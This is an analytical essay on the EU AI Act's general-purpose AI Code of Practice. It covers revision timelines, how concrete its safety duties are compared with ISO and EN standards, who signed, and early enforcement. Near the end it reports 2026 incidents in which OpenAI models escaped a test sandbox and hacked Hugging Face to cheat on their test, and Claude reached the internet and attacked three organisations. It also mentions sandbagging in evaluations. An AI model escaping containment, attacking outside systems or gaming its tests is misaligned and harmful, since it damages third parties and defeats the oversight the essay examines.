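Use inside the company is harder to address by interpretation. The Code does cover it, since signatories may proceed with developing or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, and they must run lighter tests at chosen points along the way. But several of the main deadlines depend on release. The full risk assessment and the report to the AI Office are due at least before the model goes on the market, and the yearly assessment of the Framework runs from the date of market placement. A developer could therefore use a new model internally for months and owe the Office no full report on it until shortly before release.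 Changing that would require amending a deadline in the text.

Some of the gaps may lie in the Act itself, and a new Code could not fix those. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required a report after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but that future incidents may not be covered.

The Code barely addresses automated AI research. In the report on each model, the provider must describe how it uses the model in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", so the AI Office will learn if a company is using its models to do research. But automated research is not one of the four risks that every provider must assess, although it bears on loss of control, which is one of them. Automated research could also make the Code's schedule for reassessment too slow. A provider must reassess its Framework every 12 months,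 or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the Framework is no longer adequate. The more AI speeds up research, the more can change within those 12 months, and the more depends on the company noticing and acting early.

The text's choice of subjects still holds up well, but its timetable and examples of safeguards are more dated. A standards committee that had finished in July 2025 would have had the same problem.

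### How an earlier EU code changed

The EU has already overseen a full revision of one voluntary code, the Code of Practice on Disinformation. Online platforms and advertisers signed it in 2018, and the Commission later brought it under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

| Date | Step | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | First signatures | Voluntary commitments on subjects such as political advertising and fake accounts |
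| September 2020 | Commission's assessment | Found uneven application, a lack of common definitions and too little data to measure results |
| May 2021 | Commission's guidance | Set out what a stronger code should contain |
| June 2022 | Strengthened Code | 44 commitments and 128 measures, more detailed reporting and a permanent task force |
| February 2025 | Endorsement under the DSA | The Commission and the board of national regulators accepted the text as a code of conduct |
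| July 2025 | Conversion took effect | Independent audits of the largest platforms now cover their commitments |

The history supports both sides. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an early 2025 article on the policy choices behind the AI Act's code, notes the criticism that the 2018 version lacked enforcement mechanisms and cites the 2022 version as evidence that codes can become more robust. The revision was thorough and answered many of the Commission's criticisms.

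The revision was also slow. Almost four years passed between the two texts, including 21 months between the Commission's critical assessment and the new version. If the AI Office finished a critical review of the general-purpose Code in July 2027 and rewriting it also took 21 months, the new text would arrive in spring 2029, several generations of frontier models later.

The comparison is imperfect. The signatories wrote the disinformation code themselves, and appointed experts might work faster. But the platforms had a reason to cooperate that AI developers may not have in 2027. Legislators were negotiating the DSA during the rewrite, and a credible code could help a platform once that law applied. The AI Act, by contrast, is already in force. Consent also remained a problem. Twitter signed the stronger text in June 2022 and left in May 2023, after a change of owner.

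The 2022 version provides for its own revision by committing its signatories to a task force whose job includes adapting that code to new technology. This feature would be worth copying, but the AI code's Signatory Taskforce has so far focused on coherent application.

### Does general wording last longer?

Some defenders of the Code would say that a well-written text shouldn't need frequent revision. The chairs wrote it to be "as future-proof as possible", in the European Commission's words, mostly by keeping the technical content open. Providers must carry out evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", a standard that changes as the field advances. They must also keep their own Frameworks up to date, so much of the revision happens in company documents, which the AI Office can access.

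If this is right, it is a problem for the argument that codes can provide both concrete measures and rules that keep up. The more exactly a text describes a test or a safeguard, the sooner it goes out of date. The Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations is an example. While drafting, the chairs assumed that the safety chapter would apply to 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years.

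General wording also has a drawback. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that the existing requirements leave providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate and report biological risks. Providers' methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, which makes their results hard to compare. A duty to use state-of-the-art methods may never go out of date, but it doesn't help the AI Office decide which of two incompatible evaluations to trust.

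The conflict is limited to details that depend on the technology, such as the choice of a particular test. Rules about timing and access can be specific without becoming outdated as models change. Examples are the requirement to give the AI Office access to a company's Framework within five business days, and the rule that a company may not normally hold up an outside evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days. Drafters can be as exact as they like about deadlines, access and publication without guessing what models will look like in three years.

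The Code's security rules handle technical detail with a workable compromise. An appendix lists specific protections, and a company that departs from one must put in place an alternative that achieves the same objective. Inspectors can check companies against the list, and companies can adopt better methods without anyone amending the text. This works less well when the objective itself is out of date, for instance because attackers have become far more capable than the drafters expected.

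Drafters can also divide the text so that the parts that go out of date fastest can be updated separately. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* proposed separate codes for intellectual property, transparency and risk mitigation, partly so that drafters could update one without reopening the others. The final Code partly takes this approach, with three separately authored chapters. The transparency chapter also includes an optional Model Documentation Form (Zacherl 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition).

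Dividing the code into modules makes each negotiation smaller, but somebody still has to write each new module, the Commission has to assess it and the companies have to accept it. The division also makes it easier for companies to pick the parts they like, as xAI did when it signed only the safety chapter. To stay current, a modular code would also need a small group of experts who remain on call after publication, and signatories who agree in advance to accept changes to named appendices unless they object within a fixed time. Article 56 does not appear to rule out either arrangement, and the AI Office could propose both as part of its streamlined process before the review in 2027.

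## Concrete safety measures and process requirements

The argument for codes also depends on the claim that experts write more concrete duties than committees do. The best evidence on this is the texts, and that evidence is mixed. The European Commission describes the Code's Safety and Security chapter as "concrete state-of-the-art practices", but that description fits some clauses much better than others.

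A few weeks before releasing a new model, a company's testers might find that it is very good at cyberattacks, able to discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them. No harm would have occurred yet. The document the company follows would determine what it must do next, how soon, and whom it must tell.

### From procedures to results

Safety rules differ in how much they settle in advance.

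| Type of duty | Example | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Open process | Have a procedure for managing risk | Whether the procedure exists and staff follow it |
| Specified process | Test for cyberattack ability before release, using outside evaluators | Who ran which tests, and when |
| Fixed safeguard | Encrypt the stored model | Whether the safeguard is in place and works |
| Fixed outcome | Keep a defined kind of failure below a stated rate | Whether the measured rate is below the limit |

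An auditor checking an open process mostly reads documents and interviews staff. If the company's procedure leaves the release decision to its head of research, and the head of research approved the model, the company has followed its procedure even if the decision was reckless. With a specified process, the auditor can compare the test records with the requirements and may find that a required test was late or never run, though a test run on time can still be weak. With a fixed safeguard, the auditor can try to defeat it, for instance by logging in without the required second factor. Checking a fixed outcome is the most informative because it measures the harm itself, but someone must first decide how to measure it.

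Only the open process is a pure process-level requirement. The other three can count as concrete measures if the text gives enough detail.

Such detail is of little use if outsiders cannot inspect the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance that an audit can give. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest level and considers the top two not yet feasible. It adds that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An auditor working under these limits can confirm that a company has a procedure but will struggle to determine whether it works.

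### What the safety chapter fixes and what it leaves open

Ten of the Code's twelve commitments apply only to models with systemic risk, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Most of their content specifies processes to follow.

| Part of the chapter | What the text fixes | What the provider decides | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Required contents and approval date | The policies themselves | Specified process |
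| Risks | Four that every provider must assess | Further risks, and the scenarios to study | Specified process |
| Risk tiers | Measurable and based on capabilities | Where each tier lies and what is acceptable | Specified process |
| Evaluations | Required quality and open-ended testing | Which tests to run | Specified process |
| External evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Whom to appoint | Specified process |
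| Safety safeguards | Appropriate and robust | Which safeguards to use | Close to open process |
| Security | A minimum attacker and a list of protections | Equivalent protections | Mostly fixed safeguards |
| Model Report | Contents and delivery date | How to justify the release | Specified process |
| Incidents | Deadlines by severity | Little | Specified process |
| Responsibility | Four roles to assign | Who fills them | Specified process |

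The company in the example should have planned most of its response before the test result came in. Its Framework must set out when it runs lighter tests during development, what level of risk it accepts, and which protections it will add as its models become more capable. It must also estimate when a model will pass the highest risk tier that any of the company's models has reached. The company must finish approving the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model meets the Act's systemic-risk criteria, and at least two weeks before release.

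**Risk tiers.** Cyber offence is one of the four compulsory risks, so the company cannot leave the result out of its assessment. For each of these risks, it must define tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The Code does not specify where the tiers should lie. One company could set its critical tier at a model that helps a beginner break into a small business, and another at a model that can disable a power grid on its own. Each would have to justify its choice, and the AI Office could object that a tier was not "appropriate", but it could not cite a figure from the Code to support the objection.

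CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees a benefit even in tiers that companies set themselves, because a company that must define its tiers in advance cannot flexibly adjust its tolerance when a release is at stake. This slightly overstates the constraint, since the Code allows a company to update its Framework. But the company must record how and why it changed the text and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approval, so raising its cyber tier just after a worrying test would leave clear evidence.

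**Evaluations.** The company must next measure the extent of the ability. The tests must be at least "state of the art", which the chapter's glossary defines as going beyond accepted best practice. Testers must be as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers they are worried about, so if criminal groups would give the model hacking tools, testers must too. They must also reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. These rules make a careless test easier to identify, but they do not specify which test to use or what score would count as dangerous.

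The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, though whether the Act itself requires this is a separate legal question. One of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. Models released before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the Code's risk assessment, as long as the company knows enough about them and has no reason to consider their risks unacceptable. The exception applies to each risk separately, so a company whose new model clearly outperformed the reference at cyber offence could not use the exception for that risk, but might still use it for biological weapons risk.

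The other exception applies when a company searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. An auditor could easily verify the dates of the call, but would find it harder to tell whether the company had offered terms that no good evaluator would accept.

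**Release and safeguards.** The company may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin. If they are not, it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add protections and repeat the assessment. This rule is firm, but the company chooses the threshold for acceptable risk.

The company also chooses the protections. It could train the model to refuse requests for attacks, filter what users send and receive, or give access only to vetted security firms. The chapter lists these as examples and does not require any particular one. The chosen protections must withstand attempts to bypass them, but the chapter sets no limit on how many attempts may succeed. Restricted access also needs its own testing. GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard release and have less consistently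 covered trusted access programmes, which open a model to selected users. A cyber model released only to security professionals could raise the same problem.

**Security.** The rules on protecting the model from theft are much more exact. Each company sets a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. A glossary entry reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes such outside groups as roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with strong attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. An inspector could hire a team of about that strength to test whether it can break in.

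The listed protections for unreleased models include multi-factor authentication, encryption with at least 256-bit security during storage and transport, checks of access permissions at least every six months, and background checks on people who could reach the model's parameters. Some items apply only "as appropriate". The fixed minimum does not include protection against hostile governments, but a company has to consider all the attackers it expects, given what its models can do. A model that is exceptionally good at cyberattacks would be an obvious target for hostile governments.

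In its Model Report, the company must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It must include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office does not have to rely on a summary score. The company must give the Office the report by the time the model is released, without redactions except where national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version straight away.

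The chapter therefore does not require the company to tell the AI Office about the cyber result on the day it appears. The external evaluators may know of it weeks before the Office does. The Office might have had a general warning, because reports on earlier models must describe how the company expects its models' capabilities to change. The public might learn very little, because the company has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this condition for limiting outside scrutiny.

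**Incidents.** If a model's involvement leads to real harm, directly or indirectly, the chapter sets a deadline for a first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. A worrying test result alone does not count as a serious incident.

| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
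| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. If criminals used the new model to break into a bank, the company would have five days to report it after learning that its model was involved. An auditor can easily check these dates, but it is harder to prove when a company first knew.

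**Responsibility.** Someone inside the company must also be responsible for the decision. In the arrangement the chapter offers for meeting this duty, a board committee oversees systemic risk, executives in charge of research or products manage it, an executive without such duties monitors it, and an assurance function checks the whole arrangement. Companies may organise themselves differently if they meet the general requirement. Although this is one of the chapter's more detailed passages, the European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 finds that it needs clarification more than the commitment's other two measures. The passage lists roles but does not specify how independent the monitoring executive needs to be from colleagues who want to release the model.

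### What the consensus texts would require

The closest comparisons on the consensus side are two international standards and the EU's new quality management standard. None was written for frontier models.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, procedures and assigned responsibilities through which an organisation governs its AI work. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compares it with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, because outside auditors can certify an organisation against it. The organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and it assesses risks at intervals it sets and when something significant changes. An annex lists reference controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. The standard mostly lets the organisation decide what its process requires, and outside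 auditors check whether that process exists and works as described.

A company with such a certificate would have to assess the cyber result under its risk procedure, since a sudden gain in attack ability is a significant change. But the standard does not list cyber offence as a risk that every developer must test for, or require the company to stop a release or inform a government. A certification auditor might find the case later while sampling records.

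ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) gives guidance on managing AI risk, but Kyrychenko and colleagues note that nobody can be certified against it. Bisconti and Galisai explain that European drafters use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a guidance document consists of recommendations. ISO/IEC 23894 could therefore help the company organise its thinking about the cyber result, but would not oblige it to do anything.

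EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system with written policies, procedures and instructions. These must cover, among other things, tests before, during and after development and their frequency, risk management, incident reporting and managers' responsibilities. The article lets the provider choose the tests and how often to run them, so the standard can add detail on that process. The standard does not cover frontier models as such. If the company also sold a recruitment tool built on its new model, it could use EN 18286 for that tool, but the duties the standard supports will not apply to recruitment tools before December 2027.

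| Document | Duty concerning the cyber result | Deadline | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security chapter | Full assessment, normally with external evaluators; release only if the company judges the risk acceptable; protection against theft | Before release; full report at most 15 business days after | External evaluators and the AI Office, perhaps the public in summary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assessment and treatment by the company's own method | Set by the company | Its managers, possibly a certification auditor |
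| ISO/IEC 23894 | None, only advice | None | Whoever the company chooses |
| EN 18286 | None for the model itself | None | Nobody, unless the result affects a high-risk system |

The Code is the most useful of the four for the AI Office, but the comparison is a little unfair because the standards cover everything from small chatbots to medical software. The two approaches could also overlap. Under the chapter's recitals, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions, so a company might use its ISO/IEC 42001 system to document who is responsible for what.

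### How the Code compares with company practice

Comparisons with developers' existing practices suggest that the Code's concrete requirements went further, although these comparisons measure companies' policies better than their conduct.

Henry Papadatos writes in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published two days after the Code, that no company's framework comprehensively covered all four compulsory risks. Anthropic's policy did not manage cyber risk comprehensively and did not address manipulation, while Meta's omitted loss of control. Companies also tended to compare test scores with capability thresholds without estimating how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. The Code requires such estimates, but it accepts ratings as loose as "moderate" or "critical", so this advance may be smaller than it sounds. Papadatos gave feedback on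 drafts of the Code and may be sympathetic to it.

CSET drew a similar conclusion from other assessments of the industry. Almost no companies seemed to have defined acceptable risk thresholds, and one review found that fewer than half of the companies it covered reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. A company without a threshold would have to write one down to comply with the Code.

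The most systematic comparison is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria on identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. Scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide or to check afterwards whether it had kept them. The criteria draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score does not show which of the Code's measures a company would fail. Papadatos also co-wrote the paper, so it is not fully independent confirmation of the AI Frontiers article.

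The study appeared in December 2025, five months after the Code, but it can't show whether signatories were ignoring the chapter. Signatories must give the AI Office their full Frameworks but may publish only summaries, so the versions outsiders can grade may be vaguer than the ones the Office holds. Companies' own accounts can fill little of this gap. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, but a developer's description of its own compliance needs checking.

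### How much of the concreteness comes from the experts

The Code is more specific than the three standards, but not all of its detail is new. Its incident deadlines are among its clearest provisions, and most of them came from the Act. Article 73, as adopted in 2024, gave providers of high-risk systems two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The Code applies the same periods to frontier models and adds the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Many of its protections against theft, such as multi-factor authentication and regular software updates, are established practice in computer security.

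The experts also left open the most important question, how much risk is too much, even though no consensus rule bound them. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is now enforcing the rules using definitions that still depend partly on providers' own criteria. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena says that nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. That claim is too strong for signatories, because the Code requires them to keep track of key decisions in their risk management and their reasons for relying on a particular state-of-the-art method. However, they have to provide this information to the AI Office only if it asks, and the Office still has no common threshold for judging it.

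Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents from several jurisdictions and concluded that organisations get detailed structural requirements for risk assessment but too little guidance on carrying them out. This fairly describes the Code's risk tiers, but the finding is weak evidence about the Code in particular because it covers a large and varied set of texts. Kyrychenko and colleagues also misread the Code's "trigger points" as legal thresholds of computing power, when they are moments each company chooses for extra testing.

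The experts may have left out a threshold because companies would not have signed a text that contained one, or because nobody knew how to write a good one. Papadatos leans towards the second explanation, noting that fixed thresholds are hard to define for all risks while AI risk management is so young. His example for the future is aviation, where the US regulator accepts less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Flight hours and crashes are easy to count, but there is no agreed unit for the danger of a model that can write cyberattacks. A regulator could count harmful answers, successful intrusions or the money lost, and the same model might look safe on one measure and alarming on another.

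The difference between the Code's security and safety rules gives some support to the explanation based on measurement. The same experts wrote both, for the same companies and under the same deadline. They wrote exact rules for encryption, which engineers know how to specify and test, and general ones for stopping misuse, where no method is reliable enough to prescribe. But companies have commercial reasons to prevent model theft, so they may have resisted the security rules less.

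Older consensus standards provide a better test because some are highly specific. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown controls of a chemical plant. At its strictest level, a safety function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. The standard sets no such failure rate for software and lists development and testing techniques instead. Engineers can estimate how often hardware components break down, but they can't measure software faults in the same way because those are design mistakes. Consensus drafting therefore produced a numerical limit only where failures could be measured, and relied on process requirements for the rest.

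Bisconti and Galisai identify another obstacle for general AI standards, which is that the tolerable error rate depends on the use. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards set out methods and evidence, and that separate standards for each sector add the limits. A standard written only for frontier models would avoid part of this problem because its subject is narrower, but it would still have to deal with models that millions of people use for unrelated purposes.

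Either kind of drafter could make evaluations more comparable without setting a threshold. Bisconti and Galisai suggest requiring companies to report how much results vary between runs and between hardware set-ups, and to supply test environments so that outsiders can repeat the work. Such a rule would let the AI Office compare the cyber abilities of two companies' models even while it could not say how much ability was too much. The Code calls for reproducible evaluations but does not prescribe a common format for the results. Its drafters could have added one without waiting for the science of thresholds to mature.

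## How binding a voluntary code is in practice

The safety chapter's measures matter only if companies carry them out, and the AI Act does not require any company to sign the Code. A text is formally binding if disobeying it breaks the law, and practically binding if ignoring it leaves a company worse off than following it.

The Code has very little formal force. A signatory does not breach the Act merely by skipping a measure, and may still breach it after following every one. The Code's practical force comes from the Act's own duties, which apply whether or not a company has signed. Article 53 sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds further duties only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that refuses the Code must find its own way to meet the duties that apply to it and convince the Commission that its approach is adequate.

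### The incentives to sign

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies that have not signed the Code should report how they intend to comply. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that they may also face more requests for information and for access to their models than signatories do. The Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. This helps compliance departments considerably, because they know in advance what inspectors will look for.

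The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts 3% for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. When the Commission sets the amount, it must take into account the commitments a provider made in a code. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* treats this mainly as a way to earn a smaller fine, but it also warns that signatories may face additional penalties for breaking their commitments. The risk is real because a company that dropped a safeguard it had promised in writing could hardly argue that it had not known the safeguard was needed.

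A company can also be fined without breaching any safety duty. A lawyer at Sidley Austin told The Next Web that refusing a request for information, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is enough. Article 101 of the Act applies the 3% ceiling to these failures as well, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that companies on the Commission's first list of signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since a large American company declined, but the Commission clearly meant to encourage signing.

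Companies also have an incentive not to sign. A regulator with few staff may start with signatories, because their written promises give it something to check. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* describes providers who might not sign for this reason, expecting the AI Office to first pursue signatories who have fallen short.

### Who signed and who refused

Euronews reported 26 companies among the code's first signatories in August 2025. In September 2026, a month after enforcement began, the European Commission listed 21, plus xAI for a single chapter. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were still on the list, so the drop came from smaller companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, were not on it.

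Meta is the most prominent company to have refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision eight days after the Code came out. He said the text created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews. If Kaplan is right about the scope, Meta can omit those measures and still comply, because the AI Office can enforce only the Act. But Meta would have to convince the Office that he is right, which a signatory would not need to do.

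Meta's absence from the Code has become more important. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, a model it said matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). Meta published no benchmarks with the claim, which was its third of the kind that year. If the claim is correct, a frontier company is working outside the Code. Publishing the model's weights could relieve Meta of some documentation duties, but not if the model counts as having systemic risk, which a frontier model presumably would.

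It is hard to tell whether Meta has faced consequences for refusing to sign. The Commission has not said which companies received its first requests for information, and the two it has pressed hardest in public, OpenAI and Anthropic, both signed. If refusing turns out to have few consequences, other companies may reconsider their participation when a revised Code requires more of them.

### One code or three

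xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. The Act provides for a partial signature only in the reverse case, where a provider whose models carry no systemic risk limits itself to the duties in Article 53. The Commission accepted xAI's signature all the same. Its guidelines attach the consequences chapter by chapter, so a company that opts out of one chapter loses the Code's help with those duties and keeps it for the others.

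In effect, the EU has three codes, although each chapter is labelled as part of one and the signature form refers to "the Code of Practice". This has worked well for safety so far, because a company that disliked the copyright rules could still commit to the safety measures. But a frontier developer could also sign the two easier chapters and leave out the safety chapter. No company on the September list had done so.

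Selective signing also changes the bargaining over the next version. If companies had to sign the whole code or none of it, the drafters could offer a concession on copyright in return for a stricter rule on external evaluation. When companies can sign individual chapters, they can accept the concession without agreeing to the stricter rule.

### What general validity would have done

Until July 2026, the Commission had the power to give the Code "general validity within the Union", which might have settled whether the Code bound Meta. The Act never defined "general validity".

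A co-writer of the copyright chapter reads it as making the Code the only way to demonstrate compliance, for signatories and everyone else. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* also calls this reading plausible and compares it with German labour law, where the state can extend a sector's collective agreement to employers who never accepted it, so that they cannot undercut those who did. Under this reading, Meta could still have declined to sign the Code but would have had to follow the same measures. The co-writer therefore thought that the Commission should take this step only if the Code had proved its worth and no adequate alternative had emerged.

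The narrower reading comes from data protection law, under which national authorities approve codes of conduct and the Commission can extend a code's effect to the whole EU. On this reading, general validity would have changed where the Code applied, and companies would have stayed free to choose another method. But the AI Office already supervises general-purpose models for the entire EU, so there was no national boundary for the decision to remove. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* calls both readings defensible but finds the narrower one hard to reconcile with the rest of the system.

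Because the effect of the power was ambiguous, a company deciding in July 2025 whether to sign could not know whether it would remain free to refuse. The Commission did not commit itself to either reading. The legislators then deleted the power, so companies can continue to refuse. A government that copies the EU's model could include such a power, but it should define the effect before asking anyone to sign.

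### Enforcement since August 2026

Christoph explains that the AI Office can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and finally require changes or take the model off the market. During talks about a systemic risk, a provider may offer voluntary commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding on that provider alone.

The Office has few people for this. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* estimate of about 40 people in the AI safety unit. Christoph cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a civil society group, to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and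 has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The channel may be especially useful because it does not depend on what a company chooses to disclose.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expected providers to have worked out whether the rules covered their models, prepared the documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them either to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk received further questions about their duties under Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA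 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

Non-signatories must meet the Act's own duties, which are much more general than the Code's. Mätzler's phrase about the three chapters may mean that the Office expects these companies to match the chapters anyway. If so, the Office is applying the Code to companies that refused to sign it. That would be understandable in a small unit with only one finished checklist, but a company could contest it.

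Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, has said that enforcement is not at the level it should be. Four months is too short to judge enforcement by fines. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect, yet none of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year. Outside pressure could slow enforcement further. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google in July under a competition law for digital markets, and most of the companies covered by the safety chapter are American.

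Before August, the Office could achieve little by asking. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had signed the Code the previous summer, so signing evidently did not settle the question of access.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Two cases then tested the reporting duties. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment by exploiting an unknown flaw in third-party software. They reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking, as Stan reports. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

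The basic duty to tell the regulator seems to have worked, since both companies informed EU officials, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). Outsiders can't check whether they met the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, because the reports to the authorities aren't public. It is also unclear whether the Code prompted the reports, because Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents.

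It is more doubtful that what the companies supplied was adequate. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded more information from both. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cited Euronews as reporting that the AI Office had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

Uuk reports that the Commission's November questions went further. The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Since the Commission had to ask how many incidents there were, it lacked a full account or did not trust the one it had. The Code obliges signatories to send updates and a final report on each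 serious incident, so either those reports were incomplete or some of the events fell outside what the companies thought they had to report.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies, Stanciuc reports.

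The companies may have a legal defence because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale, and Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship.

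Both companies had signed, and the safety chapter covers risks during development, so they had promised to manage those risks. The Commission, however, can fine a company only for infringing the Act or obstructing its enforcement. If the exemption applies, breaking that promise may damage a company's standing with the AI Office but would not give the Commission grounds for a fine.

The incidents have strengthened calls for independent checks. In their open letter of November, the civil society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found, and to follow up the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. Uuk reports that two members of the European Parliament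 and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined the letter. The request is reasonable, but with about 40 people the Office could verify only a few claims in depth, so it would have to choose them carefully.

### Harmonised standards are voluntary too

No law obliges a company to follow a harmonised standard either. A provider of a high-risk system may ignore EN 18286 and design its own quality management, but it then loses the presumption of conformity and has to show directly that its system complies with the Act. Under Article 43, the provider of a biometric identification system may assess its own conformity only if it applies the harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it has to pay an outside body to do the assessment.

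| | Signing the Code | Refusing the Code | Following a harmonised standard, if one existed for these models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to follow the text | None | None | None |
| What the company shows | That it follows the Code | That its own method is adequate | That it meets the standard |
| Position in a dispute | Useful evidence, no presumption | Its own evidence | The authority must disprove conformity |
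| Basis of the advantage | Mostly Commission policy | No advantage | The Act |

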